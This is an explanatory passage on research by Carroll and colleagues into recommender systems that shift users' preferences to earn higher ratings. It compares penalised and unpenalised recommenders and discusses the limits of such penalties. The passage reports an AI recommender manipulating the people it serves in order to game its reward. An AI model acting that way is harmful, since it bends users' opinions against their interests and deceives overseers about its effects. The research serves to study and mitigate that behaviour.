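The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from modification. In the owner's case, with a weight of ν on her original opinion, a modified step scores 10 and a step left alone scores 6 + 6ν, so ν must be above about 0.67. If modification could raise her new rating further, ν would have to be larger.

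Those results came from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalised one still had a much higher total across the three measures (15.52 compared with 3.36). But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, at 7.17. A designer who trusted that estimate would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they caution that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

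Both standards of acceptable change are rough. Random recommendations also influence people, and a penalty for leaving one's starting preferences discourages welcome changes, such as recovery from addiction, as well as harmful ones. This penalty could also miss a false memory of a pleasant evening, because a person's rating of that evening can rise while the kind of evening she prefers stays the same.
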